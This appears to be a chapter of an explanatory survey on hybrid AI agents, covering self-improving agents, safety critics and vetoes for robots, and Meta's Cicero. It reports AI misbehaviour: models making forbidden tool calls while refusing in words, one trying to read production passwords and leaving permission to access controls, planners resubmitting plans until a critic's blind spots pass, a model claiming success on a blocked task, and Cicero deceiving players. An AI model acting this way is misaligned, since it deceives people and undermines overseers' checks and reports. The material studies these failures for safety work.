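*GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of video games for testing self-improvement, includes a variant in which a single model, Gemma-4-31B, looks at the screen, suggests tasks, attempts them and evaluates its own progress. The model is then trained to imitate recorded attempts. Any error in how it interprets the game can affect every stage.

Coding agents can check their work more easily. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Absolute Zero, a system that generates both tasks and solutions, then runs code to determine which solutions to keep for training. Running the code can confirm that an answer is right without relying on the model's possibly mistaken beliefs. It can't confirm that the task was worth setting, so the model and its prompt still determine the goals.

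Where no such check exists, *Reward Engine* (2026) proposes building a reward for each task, testing it against counterexamples, and then holding it fixed while the agent improves, with revisions only between rounds. For the campfire, a counterexample would be a video in which the agent turns its back on a burning fire. If the reward scored that video highly, it would need correcting before training starts. This works for failures that a person or model thinks of in advance, but a grader with a blind spot may not produce the example that would expose it.

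In October 2026, Google DeepMind returned to Minecraft with a more definite goal. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes how four Gemini 4 agents had to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They controlled their characters through the same library of game functions as Voyager and succeeded after about 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. According to CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana*, this was a single documented run on the easy setting. The agents divided the work themselves, with one making tools and another gathering food, while a fifth agent watched for cheating. The researchers chose the goal, and the game determined whether the dragon was dead. Because the models had great freedom in how they pursued the goal but little in choosing it, they were translators of the researchers'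 goal to a greater degree than Voyager was, even though they are far more capable.

*RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for studying agents that improve themselves, gives the model more control over its goals. The designers' prompt sets a standing goal of improving the agent's capabilities without losing existing ones, but the agent chooses what to improve and establishes its own evidence of progress. It may retrain its model, rewrite the software around it, or both, and an accepted replacement takes over. In Voyager, GPT-4 chose the tasks but stayed the same. In *RSI-Env*, a model that gives too much weight to one kind of skill can produce a successor that gives it even more, and the successor makes the next choice. The environment checks that a replacement loads and produces output, but a version with worse judgement would also pass that check.

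## Language models that check and veto actions

Designers ask action critics whether a step succeeded, whether the robot can do it, and whether it should. A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence for a yes to the others. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the example of handing a child a hot cup of coffee, which nobody should do. A robot may be able to do this, and its camera would confirm that the child has the cup, so only the question of whether it should gives a reason to stop it.

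| Question | What the critic usually sees | When the software asks | What the verdict binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the step succeed? | Camera images, or a game character's inventory | During or after the step | Whether the agent repeats the step or moves on |
| Is the step feasible? | The proposed step and what the robot can do | Before the step | Whether the step goes ahead, if the software treats a "no" as final |
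| Is the step acceptable? | The proposed step and some rules, sometimes with images | Before the step, and in some designs again during it | The same, but only if the software holds the action back until the critic approves |

Voyager's self-verification and the success detection in Gemini Robotics belong in the first row. They can make an agent try again, but they can't undo the effects of an action, such as a spill. SayCan's value functions estimate whether a skill is feasible, but they aren't full critics, because a low estimate only lowers the skill's score. Rules of conduct in a planner's prompt don't bind the planner either, unless something else enforces them.

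### AutoRT: a filter with written rules

AutoRT uses one filter for both feasibility and acceptability. Google DeepMind ran it in four buildings to collect training data for robots. As Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues describe in *AutoRT* (2024), the robots find their own work:

1. A robot drives to a place with objects in it. A vision-language model describes the scene and lists five of the objects.
2. A language model gets this description and a list of rules, and proposes tasks such as "Pick up the stapler".
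3. In a second call, a language model checks each task against the same rules. It either assigns the task to a controller (a scripted grasping routine, a VLA called RT-2, or a person steering the robot remotely) or rejects it with a reason.
4. The software picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.

The language model sets the goals, as in Voyager, although a person can add a theme such as gardening. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts, and one person usually supervised three to five robots.

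Ahn and colleagues call the rules a robot constitution. It begins with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, but they removed the clause about letting a human come to harm through inaction and ranked the robot's self-protection above obedience. They changed the ranking because people were more likely to endanger these robots than the reverse. Other rules exclude tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment. Two more cover the robot's physical limits, since it has one arm and shouldn't lift anything heavier than a book.

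The designers wrote the constitution in advance, so it is a standing goal, but their worked examples also affect what it means. In one example, the filter accepts pouring a kettle into a plant, even though a plant is a living thing. In a test, the filter rejected moving a fire extinguisher to the floor because the extinguisher was too heavy. The filter might have let a robot with a higher weight limit move it, although people would still expect to find it in its usual place.

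In a sample of 64 scenes, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 of 259 proposed tasks to be unsafe or infeasible. The filter rejected 17 of these, or 55%, along with 28 tasks that were safe and feasible. They consider rejecting a suitable task less serious than accepting an unsuitable one. The 14 unsuitable tasks that the filter accepted were all meant for human operators, who turned them down.

They also set up five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects or people, and varied the instructions given to the proposer (the part that proposes tasks) and to the filter. The table shows the number of unsuitable tasks.

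| Instructions to the proposer | Unsuitable tasks proposed | Passed a filter without the constitution | Passed a filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest harmful tasks | 36 of 49 | 32 | 2 |
| No rules | 41 of 50 | 29 | 6 |
| Follow the constitution | 15 of 50 | 13 | 5 |

The filter caught little without the constitution. With it, the filter caught 34 of the 36 unsuitable tasks from the harmful proposer, but only 10 of the 15 from the proposer that already had the same rules. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because a careful proposer leaves out the obvious hazards, and the remaining mistakes are more often ones that a filter with the same rules also misses. A test with blatant hazards will therefore exaggerate how much a critic adds to a careful planner.

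Ahn and colleagues used other safeguards besides the filter. The robots paused when the force on a joint exceeded a limit, people could press a stop button, and staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV tests

To improve a constitution, a designer needs a way to compare it with others. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used automated methods to produce both the rules and a test for them, called ASIMOV. Semantic safety concerns what objects and actions mean. They contrast it with earlier research on robot safety, which mostly dealt with collisions and other hazards close to the robot.

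Part of the test uses pictures. According to *asimov_multimodal_auto_val*, TensorFlow's catalogue entry for some of the data, the designers altered real images to add something undesirable and paired them with good and bad instructions. For another part, which TensorFlow also lists, people took photographs and wrote instructions that can be judged desirable or undesirable only by looking at the picture. As a hypothetical example, "put the bowl on the floor" is harmless unless the picture shows chocolate in the bowl and a dog in the room. AutoRT's filter could not reliably judge such an instruction, because its prompt contains the proposed tasks but no image or description of the room.

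Sermanet and colleagues also have software amend the rules automatically, which can bring a model's judgements closer to the benchmark's answers. The amendments tend to make a constitution more general. A higher score wouldn't reveal the drawback, which is that a more general rule leaves more of the decision about what the robot may do to the model that applies it. "Don't touch knives" leaves little to interpret, but to apply "don't expose people to injury" the model has to decide whether a bread knife on the counter counts as a danger.

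*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with three parts. The first uses text descriptions of injuries, based on accident reports. The second gives the model images and a description of a particular robot, and the model has to stay within that robot's limits. The third uses video to test whether the model detects danger as it develops. The project page's examples include a box too heavy to lift and the child with the coffee, so the benchmark covers both whether an action is feasible and whether it is acceptable.

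*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots at particular sites, reports that every leading model violated the constraints at least 30% of the time on the second part. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which all now have successors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also helped to generate the test. An orchestrator with a 30% violation rate would be unreliable as the only check on what a robot may lift.

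ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, tests a model that directs VLA. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break operating limits;
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- keeping infeasible or unfamiliar tasks away from the VLA;
- asking a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear.

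The first and third of these work by withholding the call to the VLA, which leaves it with nothing to carry out. But the same model writes the sub-task and judges it, so the check is weaker than one made by a second model with different training. A request for help instead returns the decision to the owner. An orchestrator that asked about every step would break few rules but be useless, so a fair test has to penalise unnecessary questions.

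Parada refers readers to a separate safety report for details. Hansen and Xu report that the new orchestrator, ER 2, did better than version 1.6 and other companies' leading models on two other measures, following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. However, the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including healthcare and transport.

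### RoboRisk: harm that the request doesn't mention

A model can answer questions about danger correctly and still cause harm when it controls a robot arm. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let language models control such arms and had people judge the outcomes. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real robot.

| Where the hazard lies | Simulated tasks | Example |
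|---|---|---|
| In the request | 29 | The user asks the robot to put a phone in water |
| In the plan | 21 | A laptop lies between the cup and the coaster it should go on |
| In a sudden change | 15 | A cat jumps into the laundry basket as the arm lifts a dumbbell towards it |
| In a planted instruction | 12 | A note asks the robot to put a power bank in water |
| In something from an earlier round | 15 | The user asks for a pan that is being heated |

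A run counts as harmful if it causes harm or creates a clear risk of it, such as when the arm carries a knife over someone's hand. These are the results without any added protection:

| Model | Harmful runs in simulation (of 276) | Harmful runs on the real robot (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | Not tested |
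| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 |

Thirteen runs per model on the real robot are too few to rank models with similar results. Some of the harm Luna and Grok caused came from clumsy movement rather than bad decisions. Luna knocked things over in simulation, and Grok hit the table and its own wrist camera on the real robot. A critic that checks only the plan wouldn't prevent such accidents.

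The models did poorly when the request was harmless but the route was hazardous. GPT-6 Astra brought a cup of milk to the right basket but carried it over a power strip. A critic that checked only the request, or only whether the milk had arrived, would have approved this. Only the two weakest models had much trouble with planted instructions and forgotten warnings.

A low harm rate can also mean that a robot does very little. On the real robot, four of the models never safely completed either of two tasks near people, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing over a small knife. Two of the four had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, caused no harm on an adapted set of 13 simulated tasks, but it safely completed only 28.2% of runs. After the user mentioned a peanut allergy, it didn't even put down a plate. Zhu and colleagues therefore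 report safe success alongside harm, and comparisons of critics should too.

The paper also presents LEASH, a layer of separate checks on tasks and actions, which lowered the harm rate for every language model tested.

### Refusing in words while making the call

In the earlier example, a child asks for a phone on the cooktop, and the language model's refusal keeps the arm still. This assumes that a model that refuses in words also sends no command. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested this assumption on software agents that can call tools, such as a database search or a file export.

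Six models received forbidden requests in six fields, including medicine, law and finance. Most of the requests used a known trick for getting around safety training, such as asking the model to play a character without rules. Each request came with a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. Including repetitions and harmless control requests, the experiment produced 17,420 usable results. A fixed program, rather than another model, checked whether each tool call was forbidden.

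All six models sometimes refused in their final message after making the forbidden call. The worst case was GPT-5.2 with the prompt that encouraged tool use, where it had also made a forbidden call in 211 of its 266 refusals in words (79.3%). With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done this in 7.2% of its refusals. Even with the prompt that stressed safety, it happened 219 times, at rates ranging from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

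Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound. The scoring used the last message, after all the tool calls, so a model might have looked at a file, identified the problem and then withheld what it found. Withholding information can prevent harm when the tool call only reads a database, but if an arm has already put the phone on the cooktop, an apology in the last message doesn't prevent the damage.

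Inactivity also accounted for much of Claude's high safety score. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This second comparison is probably the better guide, because a kitchen robot has to act to be useful.

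Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training has mostly shaped the text that models write, and that models choose tool calls by a partly separate process. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't examine the models' internals. In *HazardArena*, training a robot to refuse through its movements worked well, which is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A log of a hybrid agent's refusals therefore can't replace a log of its commands.

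Blocking the forbidden calls reduced how often personal data reached the models' answers, by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt, but didn't measurably reduce how often the models attempted them. The models got no sign of the blocking until a call failed, after the program had already counted the attempt, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model told about a critic in advance behaves better.

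One example suggests that a planner might behave worse when it expects something else to block bad actions. Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle" the question of permission. A block was in place in this run, but without one Claude would have been relying on a check that didn't exist.

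### What the critic never sees

A critic's accuracy matters only for the actions that reach it. The share of unsafe actions it stops is

P(stopped) = P(seen) × P(stopped, if seen).

Suppose a critic blocks 90% of the unsafe actions it checks, but checks only 60% of all unsafe actions. It then blocks 54% of the total (0.6 × 0.9). Of the 46 in every 100 that go ahead, the critic wrongly approves 6 and never checks the other 40. Raising the block rate to 99% would stop about 59 in 100, whereas keeping it at 90% and checking 90% of unsafe actions would stop 81.

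Most tests in this area measure accuracy, which is easier to measure than coverage because the tester chooses the critic's input. In a working robot, coverage depends on where the designers connect the critic. If it reads only the orchestrator's sentences, it receives "close the drawer" but not the fact that the robot will use its hip to do so. A second critic that reads the same sentences would miss the same 40 actions. To find them, a tester can record everything the robot does for a week and count how many of the unsafe movements were sent to the critic.

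Showing the critic everything isn't always possible, though. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a test for whether a rule should be enforced at the moment of action. The system must be able to observe the event by the time it happens, decide whether the rule applies, and intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task. "Never open the gripper above the floor with a glass in it" probably passes. "Don't embarrass the guests" fails because the system can't decide whether it applies, and Koch and Wellbrock would leave rules like that to human judgement. Where prevention is weak, they ask whether records could at least show afterwards what happened.

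### When the planner keeps looking for what passes

The main argument for a veto is that two parts must fail before harm occurs. If a planner proposes something unsafe in 2% of tasks and a critic misses 10% of those proposals, harm follows in 0.2% of tasks. Unlike a penalty in the garden robot's objective, a veto doesn't trade safety against speed. Designers can also test or replace the critic without retraining the planner.

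The multiplication assumes that the critic misses a tenth of the bad actions this planner proposes. That assumption is risky, because AutoRT's filter missed a larger share of the unsuitable tasks when the proposer had the same rules. A critic that was trained differently, or that checks the predicted result instead of the planner's words, should make fewer of the same mistakes as the planner.

The other difficulty is that a veto doesn't change what the planner is trying to achieve. Suppose an unsafe plan has a 10% chance of getting past the critic, and after each rejection the planner submits a different version that is just as unsafe. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that one version passes is

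1 − 0.9ⁿ

after n attempts, which is 41% after 5 attempts and 65% after 10. A planner that learns what the critic approves will do better than that. It doesn't need to intend any deception, because a search for the highest score among the plans that pass will find the critic's blind spots if they contain high-scoring plans. Cartagena and Teixeira mention early signs of this in language models. After a denial, some stopped while others tried again with different tools, and in extreme cases a model reported success on a task that the software had blocked.

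AutoRT largely avoids the problem because its proposer has no particular task to get approved. The software picks at random from the accepted tasks and drops the rejected ones. In an agent that pursues a single goal, designers can get some of the same protection by limiting the number of attempts and passing the decision to a person after, say, two rejections. They can also withhold the critic's numerical scores from the planner, since a score of 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5 reveals how close a plan came to approval. The drawback of limiting attempts is that a planner whose first two routes were correctly rejected as unsafe may have had a good third one.

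A critic still cannot choose a better goal. It can reject the route through the flower bed, just as Cicero's filters can discard a message, but something else has to supply the alternative. A critic also cannot correct a failure to act, because there is no action to reject. If a pan starts to smoke while the kitchen robot is wiping the table, the critic approves every stroke of the cloth because each one is acceptable. Ahn and colleagues dropped Asimov's clause about inaction partly because their robots could do so little. If a robot could turn off the stove, its designers would have to put the duty to prevent harm into the planner's objective or into the instructions of the component that proposes tasks.

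## Cicero: a planner that decides and a language model that speaks

Meta built Cicero in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers and compete for 34 supply centres, the map regions that count towards the score. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Equally strong units block each other, so an attack usually needs support from another player's units. Agreements are not binding, so a player who promises support can attack instead.

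### From the board to a message

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe a loop that runs many times each turn. A "move" here means the orders for all of one player's units.

1. An imitation model, trained on human games, takes in the board and Cicero's conversations and estimates how likely each player is to make each move.
2. A planning algorithm called piKL adjusts these estimates towards moves that would benefit each player, and the software picks Cicero's own move.
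3. The software fixes an intent, which consists of Cicero's planned move and a move for the player it is about to write to. Among the moves that this partner might plausibly make, it chooses the one with the highest expected score for Cicero.
4. A language model generates messages from the intent, the board and the conversation. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the partner's help, the message might be a request for support there.
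5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.
6. The loop starts again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, Cicero plays its latest intended move.

The designers had to keep the language model from learning to lie, because it learned from human games in which players sometimes lied. They labelled each message with the moves that its content implied. A player about to invade Norway might write "I'll leave Norway alone," and labelling that message with the invasion would have taught the model to write reassuring messages whenever the planner chose an attack. The labels came from a separate model, which the designers trained after removing the 5% of turns in which the players' words and actions seemed to differ most. In a small test, the labels matched the messages' content 97% of the time.

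### How the planner weighs a promise

An agent that only imitated people would be easy to fool. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In human games, messages like this mostly follow real agreements, so an imitator might move the unit out even if this is a blunder. piKL therefore assumes that each player wants a high score but also stays fairly close to what the imitation model predicts. For each player it uses

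U = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the player's policy, meaning the probability of each possible move, and u(π) is the expected score. τ is the imitation model's prediction, which Bakhtin and colleagues call the anchor policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. λ sets how much that distance counts. If the expected scores stay fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to

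τ(move) × exp(expected score / λ).

Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of keeping a truce and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking would raise England's expected score from 0.20 to 0.25. piKL raises the chance of an attack to only 23% when λ is 0.3, but to 97% when λ is 0.01. Because it's unclear how opportunistic Cicero's opponents are, its predictions mix several values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments.

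For its own move, Cicero uses a simpler rule:

chosen move = arg max [ u(move) + λ log τ(move) ], with λ = 0.003.

The value u is the expected score if the other players act as predicted. A score of 1 means all the points in the game, and the average player gets 1/7, or about 0.143. This rule has no separate term for promises. A promise matters only because people who promise a move usually make it, so the imitation model gives that move a higher probability.

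Suppose Cicero has promised England to stay out of the English Channel, and could break the promise by attacking.

| Move | Expected score | Probability under the imitation model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 + 0.003 × log 0.6 ≈ 0.298 |
| Attack | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.33 + 0.003 × log 0.02 ≈ 0.318 |

Cicero attacks, even though the imitation model makes keeping the promise 30 times more likely. That ratio offsets a gain of only 0.003 × log 30, or about 0.01, so Cicero will break the promise for any attack that gains more than about one hundredth of the game's points. Even if the imitation model gave the attack a one-in-a-million chance, a gain of 0.04 would be enough, provided the planner considered that move.

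Bakhtin and colleagues set λ low so that Cicero could depart from the moves people would probably make when those moves were poor. In this example, Cicero would have kept the promise if λ had been 0.009. But a larger λ would make Cicero easier to exploit, because the term it weights rewards whatever people would do after such a conversation, and another player can write half of the conversation. The opponent who mentions a non-existent agreement about Paris would then have more influence.

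### How a sincere promise gets broken

Suppose that early in the turn the attack on England is worth only 0.29. The attack's total is then about 0.278, so Cicero plans to stay out of the Channel. The language model writes a message telling England this. The message is true when Cicero sends it, and it passes the filter that compares it with the plan.

Germany then offers to attack England from the other side. The imitation model now predicts that Germany will attack, and the expected score of Cicero's own attack rises to 0.33. The planner runs again and picks the attack, and Cicero enters the Channel when the turn ends. No step in the loop checks the new plan against the earlier promise, which affects the choice only through the imitation model's probabilities.

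Cicero could still send England a correction, but one of its filters makes that less likely. This filter estimates how each candidate message would change the recipient's move, and how that would affect the score Cicero can expect from its plan. If eight candidates differ enough in value, the software discards the three worst. A warning would let England defend itself, so it would probably be among those three. Bakhtin and colleagues added the filter because a language model that always wrote about the current plan would sometimes reveal an attack to its victim. Together with the filter that removes contradictions, it makes Cicero more likely to send England messages that are vague or about something else.

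A message can even be out of date when Cicero sends it. To keep up with five-minute negotiations, the designers ran each conversation on a separate machine and had another machine update the orders. A message from Germany could change Cicero's plan without interrupting the machine that was writing to England, so Cicero could send England a promise based on a plan it had already dropped.

### Results in play and in tests of the messages

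Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The designers didn't tell the other players that they were facing an AI until afterwards, partly because they expected people to treat it differently if they knew.

To find out what the intents contribute, two Diplomacy experts rated unfiltered messages that three versions of the language model wrote for the same 126 game situations. The experts were co-authors of the paper but didn't know which version had written which message.

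| Information given to the language model | Message fits the board | Message fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Adding the intent reduced the number of messages that didn't fit the plan from 21 to 9. About three quarters of the messages fitted the plan even in the version that received only the conversation, probably because many messages don't commit the sender to anything. The 92.9% figure is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. A fairer test would count only messages that mention a specific move.

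The filters caught many of the remaining mistakes. The nonsense filter, which combines 16 classifiers, detected 83% of the nonsensical messages in a set of 362. The contradiction filter detected 65%, or 13 of only 20 contradictory messages in a set of 1,013. The designers chose this filter's threshold using the same messages, so it may do worse on new ones. In the league games, it removed about 19% of the messages the language model generated.

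### Where Cicero's goal comes from

Nearly all of Cicero's objective is u, the expected score. It comes from a value model, a network that estimates each player's final score from the board and recent moves, without any dialogue. Bakhtin and colleagues trained this network by self-play, in which copies of the agent play one another. Its estimates depend on the games' scoring rule, which gives each player a share of the points proportional to the square of their supply centres, unless one player gets 18 centres and takes all the points. The designers chose to maximise this score, so they are the source of the goal.

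Betrayal can raise a player's score a lot under the scoring rule. Suppose that on the last turn Cicero has 10 centres and three other players have 8 each. Cicero's share is 100/292, or 34%. If it takes one centre from an ally, its share rises to 121/298, or 41%. The gain of more than 6 percentage points is about six times the value of the promise in the earlier example, and the ally has no turn left to retaliate.

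Earlier in the game, a betrayal might lose Cicero support later. The planner can account for only part of this loss, because the value model's input includes recent attacks but not the promises they broke. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect a relationship over the course of a game. Cicero's objective mostly leaves out the benefit to reputation that can lead a person to keep a promise.

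Two demonstrations show how the planner and the messages affect each other. In one, Bakhtin and colleagues held a game situation fixed and gave the language model three different plans for England. When the plan was to take Belgium, the model asked France for support. When the plan was to help France take Belgium, it offered support. In the other, Cicero was playing France and had proposed to end a fight with England, and the researchers changed only England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero pulled back its fleet and began to move its armies away. When England refused, Cicero attacked. When England asked it to abandon two important positions as well, Cicero pulled back the fleet but kept the armies in place.

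The language model that writes the messages can therefore fairly be called a "narrator", though its messages can affect Cicero's choice of move in two ways. They can change what other players do, and so which move is best for Cicero. They also become part of the conversation from which the imitation model makes its next predictions. If a promise raises the probability of the promised move from 0.1 to 0.6, that move gains 0.003 × log 6, or about 0.005, in the rule Cicero uses to choose its own move. This is enough to decide between two moves of almost equal value, but rarely enough to change the choice otherwise.

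The imitation model is also a language model, which the designers trained to predict dialogue before they trained it to predict orders. It influences Cicero's moves more than the message writer does, because it supplies the anchor policy and helps choose which moves the planner compares. The software collects up to 60 candidate moves for each player, from the imitation model and from a policy learned in self-play, and keeps the 35 that the imitation model rates as most likely. The planner may therefore never consider a strong move that no human would make. During self-play, the designers also penalised the agent for straying too far from human play. Cicero's goal is still a high score, but the people whose games make up the training data influence how it pursues that goal.

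In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing Cicero's messages affected its results. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could communicate and four couldn't. The three sent either normal messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old human games. Compared with random messages, the best alternative gained only about 0.2 supply centres, which was within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. So Cicero's moves were about as successful whatever the language model contributed.

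The result depends on the opponents, though. When Bakhtin and colleagues tested agents against opponents that only imitated human play, agents that sent no messages did badly, even when their planning was excellent. Performance depended mostly on how many messages an agent sent, and removing the intents or the filters did no harm. The imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they cooperated with any agent that wrote a lot. Six copies of Cicero were much harder to influence this way. Neither experiment shows how much the messages matter against people, who are probably harder to win over than the imitators but more responsive than Cicero.

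### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues say that they controlled the dialogue so that Cicero would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, Mike Lewis, one of them, says that they designed Cicero never to backstab intentionally, but that it sometimes changes its mind. The team gave the same explanation on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, and added that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys trust. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, the designers chose honesty for Cicero because it is useful in high-level play.

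In *AI Deception*, a survey later published in the journal *Patterns*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute the claim. They searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and found several kinds of deception.

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero reported to Germany that they were ready to attack.
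- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- After a ten-minute breakdown of the system, a player asked where Cicero had been. It replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Re-planning explains the broken agreement about troops well enough, but it doesn't easily explain the North Sea case. Park and colleagues call that case premeditated deception. They point out that Cicero reassured England after it had made the plan with Germany, so the attack can't simply have resulted from a change of plan after the promise.

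The order of the messages counts against Meta's explanation, but premeditation is harder to establish. Cicero's planner compares moves for the current turn and can't represent a scheme to win England's trust now and exploit it later. To save time, the parts of an intent that concern later turns come from a model that imitates people. An intent also can't express a conditional promise, such as defending England if someone else attacks. The language model may have written the reassurance because people in that position often write one, and the filters may have let it through because it didn't clearly contradict the current move. In that case, no part of Cicero planned the deception, but England would still have been misled. The transcripts support Park and colleagues under their definition of deception, which requires only a systematic pattern of producing false beliefs in pursuit of some other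 outcome.

The message about the girlfriend has a different cause. The planner has no information about phone calls, and the false statement did not help carry out a planned move. The language model tended to invent details about a personal life because the players in its training data often discussed theirs. Bakhtin and colleagues knew this and blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent it, but evidently that was not enough.

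A Meta spokesperson later said in response to the criticism that Cicero was purely a research project and that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy. That affects how much the deception matters outside the game, but not whether it happened.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used 24 new games with human players to measure how often Cicero misleads people. The players knew that some of their opponents were AI. Cicero won 20 of the games. Software extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the moves players made.

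| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | about 0.6% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to another human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero. That is true per message, but Cicero sends about twice as many messages. There is almost no difference when broken commitments are counted per place in a game. Cicero filled 99 places and broke 130 commitments, or 1.3 per place, while humans filled 69 places and broke 98, or 1.4 per place. The count per place matters because harmless messages don't make up for a supply centre lost to a broken promise.

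The detector is also unreliable. Only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It compares individual moves, so it misses promises of a general alliance and can't follow a long exchange like the one about the North Sea. It also counts an honest change of plan as a broken commitment. The players' suspicions don't help much. Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans, but when humans wrote to each other, the recipients correctly identified only five lies.

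Jonathan May, a co-author of that study, is blunter in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He calls Cicero's talk "garbage" and says it repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and doesn't reflect what Cicero is doing. This seems too harsh, since the experts found that only 9 of 126 messages conflicted with the plan, even before filtering. But he may be right about messages that concern alliances or later turns, which the planner barely controls.

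Researchers could use the existing records to learn more about why Cicero's messages and moves differ. Its software can log the intent behind each message, so they could compare what Cicero wrote, what it planned at the time, and what it finally did. If the message contradicts the plan at that moment, the language model and the filters are at fault. If the message matches the plan but not the final move, the planner changed course.

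### What a more honest language model would change

If Meta replaced Cicero's language model with one that never wrote anything false, Cicero would no longer claim to have a girlfriend or make promises that contradict its current plan. It would still promise to stay out of the English Channel, because that promise was true when Cicero sent it. Training the language model to be honest wouldn't change the planner's objective. After Germany's offer, the planner would still choose the attack, which scores 0.318 against 0.298 for the alternative.

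To make Cicero keep its promises, the designers would have to change how it chooses moves. A penalty of just over 0.02 for breaking a promise would be enough in the Channel example, but not on the last turn described above. A veto, like the one that protected the flower bed, would work in both cases, but Cicero's filters only check messages, so it would need a new component that checks moves and recognises promises. If that component were no more accurate than Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector, about half of its vetoes would block moves that broke no promise. A strict veto would also make Cicero keep its promises to a player who had already attacked it.

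The designers could instead require the language model to send a correction whenever the plan behind a promise changes, and exempt these corrections from the filter that removes leaks. Cicero would then tell England about the attack before the turn ended. If England could defend itself, the expected score of the attack might fall to 0.28, and the planner would return to staying out of the Channel. The honest message would change the move only because England could act on it. If England had no units nearby, Cicero would announce the attack and still carry it out.

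## V-JEPA 2: goals given as pictures

Cicero's designers fixed its goal before the first game. With V-JEPA 2, the world model that Meta released in 2025, a person gives the planner a new goal for each task, in the form of a photograph of how the scene should look at the end. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used it to make robot arms pick up cups and boxes. No language model helped control the arms, so the system isn't strictly a hybrid agent. It is still a useful comparison because only people set the planner's goals, and researchers have started to propose giving that role to language models.

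### From video to a movement of the arm

The encoder is a network that turns an image into features, a long list of numbers describing it. Assran and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the features of the hidden parts from the rest, so the data needed no labels. Because the network predicts features rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

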